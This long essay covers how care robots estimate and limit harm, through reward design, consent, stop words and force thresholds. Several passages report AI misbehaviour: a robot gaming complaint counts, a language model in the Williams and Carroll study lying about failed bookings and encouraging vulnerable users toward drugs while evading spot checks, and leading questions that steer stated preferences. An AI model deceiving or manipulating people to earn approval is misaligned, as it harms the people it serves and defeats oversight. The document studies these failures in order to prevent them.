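Many robots learn by reinforcement, which means a program tries different behaviour and repeats whatever earns a higher score. A designer who wants a gentle robot might deduct a point for every complaint.

The number of complaints is the number of painful contacts multiplied by the share that people complain about. Suppose a robot that moves nursing-home residents hurts them 100 times a month and they complain 60 times. It could learn to handle them more gently, hurting them 50 times and drawing 30 complaints. Or it could keep hurting them 100 times but get them to complain about only 30 of those. Both changes earn the same number of points for reducing complaints, but if gentle handling is slower, the second earns more overall.

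The robot could reduce complaints without reducing harm in many other ways, even without any intent to harm. It might do the difficult transfers after residents have taken their sleeping tablets, or stay close to a loud television, where complaints are harder to hear. It might respond more slowly to people who complain, until they learn not to. If it can choose whom to help first, it might leave its hurried work for residents who do not speak.

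People have made the same mistake without robots. A resident with dementia who is in pain may become agitated, and staff can calm her with an antipsychotic or treat the pain. *Management in severe dementia* reports that in patients with both agitation and pain, painkillers control the agitation better than antipsychotics and also reduce the pain. A nursing home that counted only outbursts could think either drug had solved the problem, even though a resident given an antipsychotic might still be in pain.

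Experiments have produced evidence of this kind of learning in software. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In most settings, the same model also simulated the users' feedback, which amounted to a thumbs up or thumbs down for each conversation. After each round, the team trained the model to produce more of what had earned approval.

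In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model told them about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The booking had still failed, but the users did not know.

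In another setting, which resembled therapy, the team had most users reward sound advice and a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, reward encouragement to do things such as taking drugs. Even when the minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. Anyone who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen little wrong. In a nursing home with 100 residents, two who cannot complain would be just as easy to miss in the monthly total.

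Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training. That improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using language models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

The users were simulated, and the team admits that some of them behaved unrealistically. The model was also small and only produced text. A robot learning by trial and error on real patients would have far fewer attempts to discover such tricks. But designers increasingly train robots in simulation, where a robot can make many attempts, and a simulated patient who complains whenever she is hurt would have the same weakness as these users.

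### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiles

The most famous argument about this problem concerned happiness rather than pain. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's laws because rules are always ambiguous, and worried that a machine would look for loopholes in them. He proposed giving machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

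Hibbard saw some of the risks and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would be disastrous. Hibbard quotes his message in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could meet its goal by giving everyone a euphoric drug or by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to make the mannequins.

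Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of failure and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared it with a story, possibly untrue, about an army program that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. In the story, all the training photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the program learned to detect clouds.

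Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. In an email of 5 June 2006, he also complained that Yudkowsky had ignored his newer 2004 design, in which the machine never stops learning what happiness looks like and people correct it by agreeing or disagreeing with its judgements.

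In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that this kind of learning has the fault whichever program the army used. While the machine is weak, it cannot make billions of tiny smiling faces, so nobody can mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, they vastly outnumber its makers' frowns. In a later message he separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Any competent machine can distinguish a smiley face from a human smile. Whether it counts both as happiness depends on how it generalizes from its training examples, and the examples alone don't determine that. He thought the 2004 design had the same flaw, since the machine could build tiny loudspeakers that voiced agreement.

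In his answer of 15 June 2006, Hibbard argued that people understand one another because they broadly agree about what is a human and what is a smile. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would, he argued, learn to classify as they do. He withdrew the idea of building in a fixed recogniser, though he was not sure that it would inevitably have failed.

Hibbard reasonably argued that a machine that learns continuously from people's corrections is less likely to make the smiley-face error. Yudkowsky's example also made the danger easier to dismiss than it should have been. But consensus is a weaker guide than Hibbard assumed, at least for pain. The study of imagined faces of pain and orgasm found that viewers can agree closely about what an expression looks like even when the face they imagine differs from the faces people actually make.

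The objection about the drug is stronger, because it applies even when the machine correctly recognises real people with real smiles. A machine rewarded for happy faces would still be rewarded for drugging everyone, however well it recognised those faces. Similarly, a care robot that detected every "ouch" and was rewarded for hearing none would still be rewarded for keeping its patients too drowsy to speak. The robot would need only some influence over whether people complain, not superintelligence.

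Hibbard later accepted much of this. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people so that they expressed more happiness, and illustrated this with a robot that performs brain surgery on the man it is supposed to help. His solution is for the machine to score a possible future *h* by what a person values today, *u*_now(*h*), rather than by what she would value after the machine has acted, *u*_later(*h*). The machine then gains nothing by altering her, because her altered opinion doesn't affect the score.

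To find *u*_now(*h*), the machine would build a detailed model of the person as she is today, let the model explore a simulation of the future, and have it rate that future from 0 to 1. Nobody can build such a model, but a care robot could follow a crude version of the rule. Before giving a resident a sedative, it could ask whether she wants to be drowsy all afternoon, and ignore how contented she looks afterwards. The drawback is that the rule also ignores changes of mind that people have for good reasons. A man who dreaded the robot on Monday may really have come to like it by Friday.

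### Complaints as evidence

A more general remedy is to define the robot's objective in terms of the person's actual condition rather than her complaints. The robot cannot observe that condition, so it treats anything she says or does as evidence about it.

Suppose that a lift hurts a resident 20 percent of the time. She complains in 80 percent of the lifts that hurt and 5 percent of those that don't. If she is silent, the probability that the lift hurt her is

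(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

so her silence lowers the robot's estimate from 20 to 5 percent. Now suppose the robot lifts her next to a television so loud that it could not hear her. It would then hear nothing whether or not the lift hurt, so silence is no longer evidence and the estimate stays at 20 percent. A robot that lost a point for every complaint would have gained from the noise. This one has only lost information, and has a reason to turn the television down.

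The same calculation works for people who cannot reliably complain. If a resident with dementia complains about only 30 percent of the lifts that hurt her, her silence lowers the estimate to 16 percent. If a man has no feeling in his legs and is no more likely to complain when a lift injures him than when it doesn't, his silence leaves the estimate unchanged, and the robot should look for other evidence, such as a mark on his skin.

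These inferences depend on the robot's model of how people behave. If the designer assumes that everyone complains 80 percent of the time, the robot will wrongly take the numb man's silence as evidence that he is unharmed. The studies of pain relief suggest that trained staff make much the same error.

The model must also include the robot's own influence on people. A robot that learns what people want from what they say may try to get them to express aims that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this from simpler cheating, in which a machine tampers with its reward signal. For example, a care robot might ask, "You don't mind if we do this quickly, do you?" A compliant resident agrees, and the robot concludes that she prefers speed.

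If the robot knew that she would agree to a leading question whatever she wanted, her answer would not change its estimate, and it would gain nothing by asking. More generally, a robot with a correct model cannot expect to lower its estimate of pain, on average, by choosing what to listen to. In the example, it hears a complaint after 20 percent of lifts, which raises the estimate to 80 percent, and silence after the other 80 percent, which lowers it to 5 percent. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average to the original 20 percent. A robot with a wrong model might be able to lower its estimate this way, and a designer will find it hard to model exactly how a frightened or confused person responds to pressure from a machine.

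Treating everything as evidence also makes "stop" less reliable as a command. If a robot estimates a 99 percent chance that it isn't hurting a man, one complaint may not lower that estimate enough to make it stop, and it might calculate that finishing the job is best for him. A designer can let the robot weigh groans and grimaces as evidence, but "stop" has to end the contact whatever the estimate, even if it is correct, unless the person has agreed on a different word beforehand.

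## When pain or injury is wanted: treatment, sport and consent

People sometimes want a robot to do something that hurts. A patient may need a machine to take blood or force a stiff elbow straight, and a man with a sore back may like a painful massage. A controller that counted all pain as harm would refuse these jobs, but one that ignored pain could injure people. A force sensor also cannot measure consent, which is part of what separates a wanted stretch from an assault.

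### Harms and wrongs

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg separated two senses of "harm". In the first, something harms a person when it sets back her interests, such as her interest in having a working hand. In the second, someone harms her by wronging her, which means violating her rights.

Harming someone and wronging them usually go together, but the philosopher Patrick Lin gives examples of each without the other in *Would 'Deviant' Sex Robots Violate Asimov's Law of Robotics?* Someone who secretly reads your diary and never uses what they learn has wronged you, though you are hardly worse off. A boxer who knocks out your tooth with a fair punch has harmed you but not wronged you, because you agreed to the match and knew the risks.

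The boxing example relies on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which *Consent to Harm* (2009) translates as "to one who consents no wrong is done". Feinberg made this maxim part of his liberalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he thought the only good reasons for making something a crime were wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others, and the maxim excludes acts to which the other person agreed. A boxer who loses a tooth has still suffered a setback, despite having consented to the fight.

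### A robot asked to inflict pain

In a 2018 Forbes article, Lin considers whether a robot would break Asimov's First Law by spanking, whipping or tying up a user who has asked it to. He thinks the answer also matters for medical and care robots.

Lin first appeals to net benefit, the same kind of comparison that justified the surgeon's cut. Drilling a child's tooth saves her from something worse, and the user's pleasure presumably outweighs the pain. He acknowledges that a robot might have to add up a huge range of future effects to make the comparison.

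He counts a harm as wrongful if the person suffers it unwillingly and nothing justifies it, so a whipping that the user requested is not wrongful. If the robot goes too far and carries on despite protests, without good reason, it wrongs the user by overriding his wishes. On this account, a protest can make a previously permissible blow wrongful even if the force stays the same. By ignoring the protests, the robot also breaks Asimov's Second Law, which tells robots to obey people unless that would conflict with the First.

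Net benefit and autonomy can conflict. A child may scream at the dentist although the drilling is good for her, and a man may ask for a beating he will regret. Lin lets a good reason override a protest, as when a parent has a child's cavity treated. This exception is sensible for parents, but it is risky for a robot that stretches people, because the robot could nearly always calculate some long-term benefit from finishing the stretch. The robot should stop when a competent adult protests.

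In Stanford CIS's *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, the law professor Ryan Calo also uses boxing to argue that consent can excuse what looks like a violation of the First Law. He adds that a robot forbidden to cause pain could not drag an injured person out of a burning building. The rescue would be justified by its net benefit rather than by consent, since the person may be unconscious.

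The philosopher Tom Sorell disagrees with both of them in a set of short answers Gizmodo collected from academics. He points out that sadomasochistic sex often involves real injury, which the participants may enjoy. If consent meant there was no injury, it would be hard to explain what makes this kind of sex distinctive. He concludes that a robot that carries out such a request cannot also be obeying Asimov's laws.

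The disagreement affects how a designer would write the software. In the *AGENTSAFE* formula, an action is unsafe if harm(*a*, *x*) > τ*ₓ*. On Lin's account, agreement lowers the harm value, because wanted pain is not harm in the ordinary sense. On Sorell's, the harm value stays the same, and a designer who wanted to permit the action would have to raise the threshold τ*ₓ*. The robot might behave the same either way, but the second method keeps a more accurate record. If a man agrees to a hard massage and the robot cracks his rib, the log should still show the injury.

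### Machines that hurt in order to treat

A blood test requires a small injury of fixed size, so a patient can accept or refuse it but not adjust it. The Aletta, a robot authorised by the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), finds a vein and inserts the needle by itself. According to the FDA, the patient or a trained supervisor presses a button to start, and the needle detaches if the patient moves too much. The robot therefore does not have to determine whether the patient flinched, sneezed or changed her mind. A press of the start button does not always show that the patient agrees, because the supervisor may have pressed it.

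In a trial reported by epocrates, the Aletta succeeded on the first attempt in 94.5 percent of 1,633 patients and failed on the first attempt in about 90. A patient who agreed to one needle has not necessarily agreed to a second. In *Novel Method for Routine Ultrasound-Guided Serum Collection for Biomarker Analysis*, two researchers took samples from around the knee by hand, and 4 of the 32 participants asked them to stop because of pain. Two did so during the first attempt, one during the second and one during the third. People also change their minds before the needle goes in. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* reports that 75 of 6,255 patients who had been willing to use another robot later opted out.

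Stretching robots have a force that the person can help to set. Isobe, Hirokawa and colleagues (2026), in *Shoulder-wearable soft robot for assisting older adults in scapular stretching*, describe a brace with cables that pull the shoulders back. Before the first session, an experimenter slowly increases the pull until the wearer says that it feels "just right" without pain. The tension at that moment becomes the target, *F*_ref. The controller compares it with the measured tension *F* about 40 times a second:

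- If *F* < *F*_ref, it keeps pulling.
- If *F*_ref ≤ *F* < *F*_max, it stops pulling further and holds the stretch.
- If *F* ≥ *F*_max, it loosens the cables and ends the session.

The safety limit *F*_max is *F*_ref + 19.6 newtons. The pull may last at most 12 seconds and the hold at most 5 seconds. There is also an emergency stop button. Nine men aged 68 to 74 chose targets between 98 and 137 newtons, and none complained of pain.

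The fixed margin of 19.6 newtons is 14 percent of the highest target and 20 percent of the lowest. For someone who could bear only 49 newtons, it would be 40 percent, so the most sensitive users could get the largest overshoot in proportion to what they chose. The stored number also differs from the force on the body. When Isobe and colleagues tested the device on a spring with a target of 49 newtons, cable friction limited the force on the spring to 35 newtons. With smoother cables, the device would pull harder at the same setting than the wearer had agreed to.

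Stiff joints after a stroke need stronger treatment. The elbow robot in *Effect of Stretching of Spastic Elbow Under Intelligent Control* (Rao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) slows down as the joint resists and typically stops at 10 newton-metres, the torque from a 40-newton push on the forearm 25 centimetres from the elbow. It checks the joint's position and resistance 2,000 times a second, and two mechanical stops prevent it from overstretching the joint even if the software fails. Eight stroke survivors had about 20 two-minute rounds of stretching, and the team adjusted the settings between rounds according to the participants' discomfort. If a participant reacted during a round, the robot reversed. All eight said they "felt good" about the stretching, though the study had excluded anyone with severe pain in the arm.

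A therapist can also set the limit. In *Effects of Robot-Aided Rehabilitation on the Ankle Joint Properties and Balance Function*, a physiotherapist stretched the ankle by hand and listened to the patient before choosing the robot's torque limit for each session, typically 15 to 20 newton-metres for bending the foot upwards. The treatment in *Intensive In-Bed Sensorimotor Rehabilitation of Early Subacute Stroke Survivors With Severe Hemiplegia* aims to extend the ankle's range, so the robot moves the ankle slightly beyond its current range.

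Massage robots give the user more control. The one in *Enabling Massage Actions* (2022) presses gradually until it reaches a preset force. Aescape's commercial machine lets customers change the pressure during the massage and has a red button that stops it and moves the arms away. Aescape's founder, Eric Litman, told *Fortune* that the arms were deliberately made too weak to hurt anyone. Weak arms are a good safeguard, but his claim is probably overstated because pain thresholds vary so much.

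Care robots may touch several parts of the body at once. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, worked on a robot arm that washes a person in bed. They gave each simulated user a comfort limit for each body part *b*:

*f*_max(*b*) = 0.7 · *f*_pain(*b*) · *S*

Here *f*_pain is a pain limit from the study by Behrens and colleagues. *S* comes from a survey that asked 98 people where they would accept a robot's touch. It is the number who chose a given body part divided by the number who chose the most popular part. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and half as many people chose the part as chose the most popular one, the comfort limit is 35 newtons.

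The formula multiplies a measure of harm by a measure of permission. Few people chose the buttocks, presumably because that area is private rather than tender. A robot that touched someone there without permission would wrong that person even if it was gentle, so a low force limit is a poor substitute for asking.

The robot also accepts spoken corrections. It treats "my stomach hurts a bit" as a request to lower the limit for the abdomen slightly, then moves away and works out in simulation how to continue, because easing off one place can increase the force on another. In a separate test, 10 of 11 people preferred to describe their discomfort rather than give a number in newtons.

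### What the controller has to store

A controller needs a record of consent that it can compare with what it is about to do. "The patient consented" is too vague for this. The table gives an invented example of such a record for a shoulder stretch.

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Who agreed | The patient, whose identity the robot has checked |
| To what | Slow pulls, with no jerks |
| On which part of the body | Both shoulders, but not the neck |
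| Up to what limit | 100 newtons at the cable, and no pain |
| For how long | Ten stretches today, each of at most 17 seconds |
| How she can withdraw | By saying "stop" or letting go of a switch |

While every entry matches the situation, the greatest force the robot may use is

*F*_allowed = min(*F*_agreed, *F*_ceiling)

where *F*_ceiling is a limit that the patient cannot change. If the agreement has expired, or another patient is wearing the brace, the robot should return to the limits for people who have agreed to nothing. If she withdraws her agreement, it should end the contact altogether, since a lighter stretch would still be one she has refused.

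The robot can act at once on a request for less force, even if it may have misheard. It should confirm a request for more force before acting on it, then increase the force in small steps. It should not use leading questions to prompt requests for more force.

When someone else consents for a patient, as a daughter might for a father with dementia, the record should name that person. If the patient pulls his arm away, the robot should still stop and let a human decide whether to continue.

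### Stop words

Many people who practise sadomasochistic sex agree on a safe word, because "no" and "please stop" may be part of the game. Noreen Herzfeld, another of the academics in Gizmodo's collection, suggests "eggplant" and thinks it would be easy to program. An agreed word is a more reliable signal than a cry because the person has fixed its meaning in advance and has little reason to say it in other situations.

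Suppose that a patient wants to stop during 5 percent of the moments in a hard stretch. She groans in 80 percent of those moments, but also in 60 percent of the others, because the stretch is strenuous. Hearing a groan therefore raises the probability that she wants to stop only from 5 to 7 percent. Now suppose that she and the robot have agreed on a stop word, which the robot hears in 90 percent of the moments when she wants to stop and, by mistake, in 0.1 percent of the others. Hearing the word raises the probability to 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but a system that relied on groans would have to be extremely accurate to match the word.

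In treatment, the word that stops the robot should normally be "stop". Patients do not say it playfully during physiotherapy, and someone in sudden pain may forget a code word. If people do choose another word, the robot should also stop when a button is pressed.

A stop word fails when the person cannot say it or the robot cannot detect it. The person may have fainted, lost her speech after a stroke, or have her face pressed into a massage table. Herzfeld warns that a submissive partner sometimes has to trust the other person to notice trouble. In the same collection, the computer scientist Ruth Aylett doubts that people would want their safety to depend on speech recognition.

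A switch that the person must keep squeezing avoids some of these problems, because the robot stops if she faints and her hand relaxes. It could fail if a spasm clenched her hand, so a stroke patient should hold it in her unaffected hand. Ordinary emergency buttons, such as the two handheld switches in *Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation of Ankle Plantar Flexors Spasticity*, do not help someone who has fainted.

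Stopping can also cause injury. *Effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy on ankle rehabilitation* warns that an abrupt stop may hurt the foot. A stretching robot should therefore release the tension smoothly, and a robot drawing blood should withdraw the needle.

### Limits that agreement cannot raise

The opposing view is that a robot should never cause certain injuries, even if the person consents. English law takes this view of many fights. *Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980* (1981) concerned two teenagers who settled an argument with a fist fight in the street, which left one with a bleeding nose and bruises. The Court of Appeal held that agreeing to fight is no defence if someone intends or causes "actual bodily harm" without good reason. It made exceptions for properly conducted sport and reasonable surgery, which it considered in the public interest. Since bruises can count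 as actual bodily harm, a robot designer who followed the same principle would need a good reason for bruising people as well as their permission.

Cases about sex have been more controversial. In the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), a group of men lost their appeal, by three votes to two, against convictions for injuries inflicted during consensual sadomasochism. The Student Lawyer's *R v Brown 20 Years On* reports the objection that people are allowed to consent to smoking, tattoos and martial arts. It also contrasts the decision with ICLR's *R v Wilson (Alan)* (1996), in which the Court of Appeal found that a man had acted lawfully when he branded his initials on his wife's buttocks at her request.

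Under the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, consent is no defence to inflicting "serious harm" for sexual gratification, which includes actual bodily harm. Guildhall Chambers' *Non fatal strangulation* (2023) explains that consent is a defence to strangulation but may not protect someone who causes serious harm. A person can therefore do only what his partner agreed to and still lose the defence because of the injury that results. A robot that could not predict the injury could likewise keep to what a person agreed to and still cause harm that consent does not excuse.

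Hard paternalism means overriding a competent adult's free choice for her own good. Feinberg opposed using it to justify criminal laws, and anyone who agrees with him may object to a robot that refuses an informed request. But a robot's ceiling can be justified without paternalism, because the robot may have recorded the agreement wrongly, misheard the stop word or failed to notice that the person has fainted. The robot may also have broken a bone before the person withdraws her agreement to further pressure.

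The ceiling has to depend on the job. A surgical robot needs a higher one than a massage robot because it has to cut. Where possible, the ceiling should be built into the machine, like Aescape's weak arms or the mechanical stops on the elbow robot. If a treatment needs more force, a clinician who has examined the patient can raise the ceiling beforehand. The patient should not be able to raise it by talking to the robot during the session, because a misheard word or pressure from someone else in the room could change the setting.

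## Combining several imperfect measures in one controller

A robot that dresses people has to touch them, and no single measure of harm is enough to guide it. Suppose a robot is helping an 84-year-old woman into a cardigan. A stroke has made her left arm stiff and partly numb. The robot is pulling on the shoulder of the cardigan, and the sleeve has caught on her elbow. If the robot keeps pulling, the sleeve may slip over the elbow, or her shoulder may turn further than its tendons can stretch.

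The controller can keep an estimate of harm below a fixed limit, weigh it against progress, or treat it as a reason to stop and ask. Designers disagree about which is best, and the answer depends largely on how the robot behaves under each when the estimate is wrong.

### Five readings of one arm

The table gives invented readings for the moment when the sleeve catches.

| Measure | Reading | What it can miss |
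|---|---|---|
| Force at the robot's wrist | 5 newtons | Which way the pull is turning her shoulder |
| Strain in the shoulder tendons, from a model | Close to the maximum | How stiff her own shoulder is |
| Pain recogniser watching her face | No pain | Damage she cannot feel |
| Her own words | No complaint | Damage she cannot feel |
| Vision-language model | Ordinary dressing, no danger | The elbow, which the cloth hides |

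*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit of 5.4 newtons for a dressing robot. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) treats anything up to 15 newtons as normal, and ISO/TS 15066 allows 150 newtons for clamping an upper arm. A gentle pull can stay within all three limits and still bring a stiff joint to the end of its range.

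*Biomechanics-Aware Trajectory Optimization for Online Navigation during Robotic Physiotherapy* (2024) describes how a robot can estimate strain in the tendons of the rotator cuff, which surrounds the shoulder joint. A computer model of the bones and muscles calculates the strain in each tendon for different positions and loads. The developers store the results as maps that the controller can look up while the arm moves. One version shows the highest strain in any of the tendons. Electrodes on the skin cannot provide these strain estimates because the tendons lie too deep.

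A model built for an average shoulder may not fit hers. *Manip4Care* (2025), a system in which a robot repositions a person's limbs, assumes a smaller shoulder range for older people. In simulation the arm rarely went far beyond its range, but the physical test used a mannequin whose shoulder turns about only one axis. Figures for her age group would probably still overestimate the range of a shoulder stiffened by a stroke. The controller also has to know where her arm is, and the sleeve covers part of it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* that a small change in elbow angle can snag the garment without the camera detecting it.

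A majority vote would wrongly keep the robot pulling, because four of the five measures indicate no problem. The pain recogniser and the woman's silence provide almost no information about a shoulder she can barely feel, and the elbow is out of the vision-language model's view. Stopping whenever any measure raises an alarm would avoid this mistake but cause more false alarms. If each of the five measures gave a false alarm in 2 percent of checks, independently of the others, the robot would stop needlessly in almost 10 percent of checks.

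### A limit or a cost

Let *g*(*a*) be the progress that a movement *a* makes, in centimetres of arm covered, and *ĥ*(*a*) the harm the robot predicts from it, represented here by force in newtons. A controller with a limit solves

maximise *g*(*a*) subject to *ĥ*(*a*) ≤ *τ*

A controller with a cost solves

maximise *g*(*a*) − *λĥ*(*a*)

where *λ* is the number of centimetres of progress that the designer would give up to avoid one newton. Suppose the robot has three options.

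| Movement | Progress | Predicted force |
|---|---|---|
| Pull straight along the arm | 5 cm | 9 N |
| Ease the cloth round the elbow | 3 cm | 5 N |
| Wait | 0 cm | 1 N |

The robot eases the cloth round the elbow when it has a force limit of 5.4 newtons. If a cost term replaces the limit, the robot does this only when *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.75. It pulls straight at lower values and waits indefinitely at higher ones.

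Both controllers fail if the predictions are badly wrong. If the robot predicts half the true force, the straight pull appears to need 4.5 newtons, which is within the limit, and it also has the lowest cost when *λ* is 0.6. If the robot predicts double the true force, both controllers wait.

Smaller errors affect a limit and a cost differently. With a limit, an error has no effect until it moves the prediction across *τ*, and then the robot's choice can change abruptly. But if the designer knows that predictions are never more than 1 newton too low, she can set the limit at 4.4 newtons and be sure that the force won't exceed 5.4. A cost gives no such assurance. With *λ* at 0.6, the robot would choose a yank that covered the last 20 centimetres with a force of 20 newtons over all three options in the table. The advantage of a cost is that it favours a force of 1 newton over one of 5, while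 a limit of 5.4 permits both equally.

Dressing robots have used predicted force on the person both as a quantity to reduce and as a limit. *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Erickson, 2017) describes a controller that favours movements with the lowest predicted force. Sun and colleagues' robot predicts the force of each movement in a set of candidates from the camera's view, the last five force readings and the movement itself, and discards those above 5.4 newtons. It then chooses the remaining movement that a controller trained in simulation rates highest.

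Ten people aged 19 to 36 tried it while holding their arms still. The robot covered 81 percent of the arm on average, compared with 71 percent for each of two controllers without the limit, and it exceeded 5.4 newtons by much less than they did. The limit probably helped the robot cover more of the arm because avoiding high predicted forces also kept it away from snags. In simulation, Sun and colleagues also tested controllers trained with a penalty on high forces. One covered slightly more of the arm than the controller with the limit (77 percent compared with 74) but exceeded the force threshold by nine times as much on average.

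Hao and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, found the opposite when people moved their arms. They trained a controller that took the current force as an input, using a reward for progress minus a penalty for force. In simulations with moving arms, it covered 64 percent of the upper arm, compared with 37 percent for the controller with the limit. They explain that a forecast of the next step's force is less useful when the arm's future position is unknown. In a study with 12 people aged 21 to 39, participants also gave the new controller better ratings for force and comfort. But the main comparison measures how much of the arm the robot dressed, not how hard it pulled, so it does not show that a penalty is safer than a limit.

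A limit also needs a rule for what the robot does when no movement satisfies it. In the study by Sun and colleagues, this happened in 4 percent of steps, and the robot then took the movement with the lowest predicted force. In effect, it was minimizing force rather than limiting it when the danger was greatest. This would probably happen more often with a stiff arm and a caught sleeve.

Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, deal with conflicting limits by ranking them. A control barrier function slows a robot as it approaches a limit. In a simple version, if *m* is the margin left before the limit, the controller must keep

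d*m*/d*t* ≥ −*αm*

With a limit of 5.4 newtons, a current force of 4.4 newtons and *α* at 2 per second, the force may rise by at most 2 newtons per second. At 5.2 newtons, it may rise by only 0.4 newtons per second. When two such rules conflict, the controller relaxes the lower-ranked one. In the dressing example, a designer could rank shoulder strain above force on the skin, and both above progress, so that the controller could not allow extra strain for the sake of progress. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm. The method also lets a designer rank performance above safety, which would be a mistake here.

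### When to stop

The third use of a harm estimate is to decide whether to carry on at all. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will harm the woman, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. If the robot continues, the expected loss is *pL*. If it stops, and stopping prevents the harm, the only loss is the cost of having stopped for nothing, which is (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Stopping is better when

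*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the harm is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1 percent. It should therefore stop even when it is 98 percent sure that it is doing no harm.

Under this rule, the same lack of a pain signal can justify different decisions. Suppose the strain estimate implies a 2 percent chance that another pull will injure the shoulder. Suppose also that, in a person with normal feeling, the pain recogniser detects no pain in 40 percent of the moments when injury is close and 90 percent of the others. If it detects none now, the probability of injury falls to 0.9 percent, just below the threshold, so the robot may continue. For the woman with the numb arm, the lack of a signal is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 2 percent and the robot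 should stop pulling. Asking her whether the shoulder hurts would help little for the same reason, so the robot should ask a carer to look at the elbow.

The probability has to cover the whole period in which the robot could still prevent the harm. If a robot checked once a second and each time found a 0.5 percent chance of injury during the next second, it would never reach the threshold, but the risk over a minute of dressing would be 26 percent.

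The stopping rule depends on how often harm follows a given score, but few of the measures supply that probability. The risk map by Chen and colleagues, for example, only ranks situations, and calling a tendon strain "close to the maximum" doesn't give a probability of harm either. For older people with stiff, numb arms, designers would have to start with a guess and record how often harm occurs.

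Sensors can't measure *L*/*C* either. If a designer sets the ratio to a million, the threshold falls to one in a million, no monitor can show that the risk is below it, and the robot never moves. The woman then stays undressed or waits for a carer. *C*, the penalty for stopping, therefore has to include the consequences of the robot never resuming, which are much worse than a few seconds of delay.

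### False alarms and the off switch

At a threshold of 1 percent, a robot can be right to stop even if 99 of its 100 stops are needless, because those 99 stops lose 99*C* and the other prevents a loss of 100*C*. The robot should therefore stop when the recogniser in the earlier base-rate example raises an alarm, since 8 percent of its alarms were true, well above the threshold. It should also stop for the monitor that Chen and colleagues tested in *HazardArena*, which had a 93 percent detection rate and a 22 percent false-alarm rate for dangers to people. An alarm from that monitor would raise the probability of danger from 1 percent to only 4 percent, but that is still enough to justify stopping.

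This reasoning assumes that the monitor stays on. Suppose it makes 10,000 checks, harm is about to happen in 100 of them, and the loss counts each needless stop as 1 and each harm as 100. A sensitive monitor that catches 90 percent of the harms and gives false alarms in 10 percent of the other checks has a loss of 1,990, with 990 from needless stops and 1,000 from missed harms. A less sensitive monitor that catches 60 percent of the harms and gives false alarms in 1 percent of the other checks has a loss of 4,099. With the monitor off, the loss is 10,000.

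The sensitive monitor looks twice as good, but if it irritates the staff into switching it off, the loss goes back to 10,000 while it is off. If it is off more than about 26 percent of the time, the quieter monitor does better, provided they leave that one on. A designer therefore needs to find out what people do with the monitor after a month, as well as how accurate it is.

A milder response to weak evidence can reduce the irritation. Suppose a needless slowdown is a tenth as bad as a needless stop, and slowing down prevents half of the harm. By the same calculation, the robot should slow down when *p* passes 0.2 percent and stop when it passes 1.8 percent. Most false alarms would then cause a brief slowdown that the woman might not notice. The designer should also separate the switches, so that staff who turn off an annoying face recogniser do not also turn off the force limit.

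### When stopping injures

The stopping rule assumed that stopping does no harm, but it can be dangerous to stop when a robot has trapped someone's hand or is lifting a patient. In the dressing example, stopping would leave the woman's arm raised, the sleeve tight and her shoulder still close to its limit.

If stopping has a probability *q* of causing an equally serious injury, the threshold becomes

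*p* > (*C* + *qL*)/(*C* + *L*)

Suppose that freezing with her arm raised would injure her 5 percent of the time. With *L* a hundred times *C*, the robot should freeze only if the risk from pulling is above 5.9 percent, so a 2 percent risk does not justify it. If letting the sleeve go slack and lowering her arm along the path it came by would injure her only 0.1 percent of the time, the threshold for doing that is 1.1 percent, and the robot should do it.

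*Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, examines how a robot should react after it hits someone. They write that most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the crushing that follows a collision rather than from the first blow. A rapid stop has become the only standard reaction, but it can trap the person.

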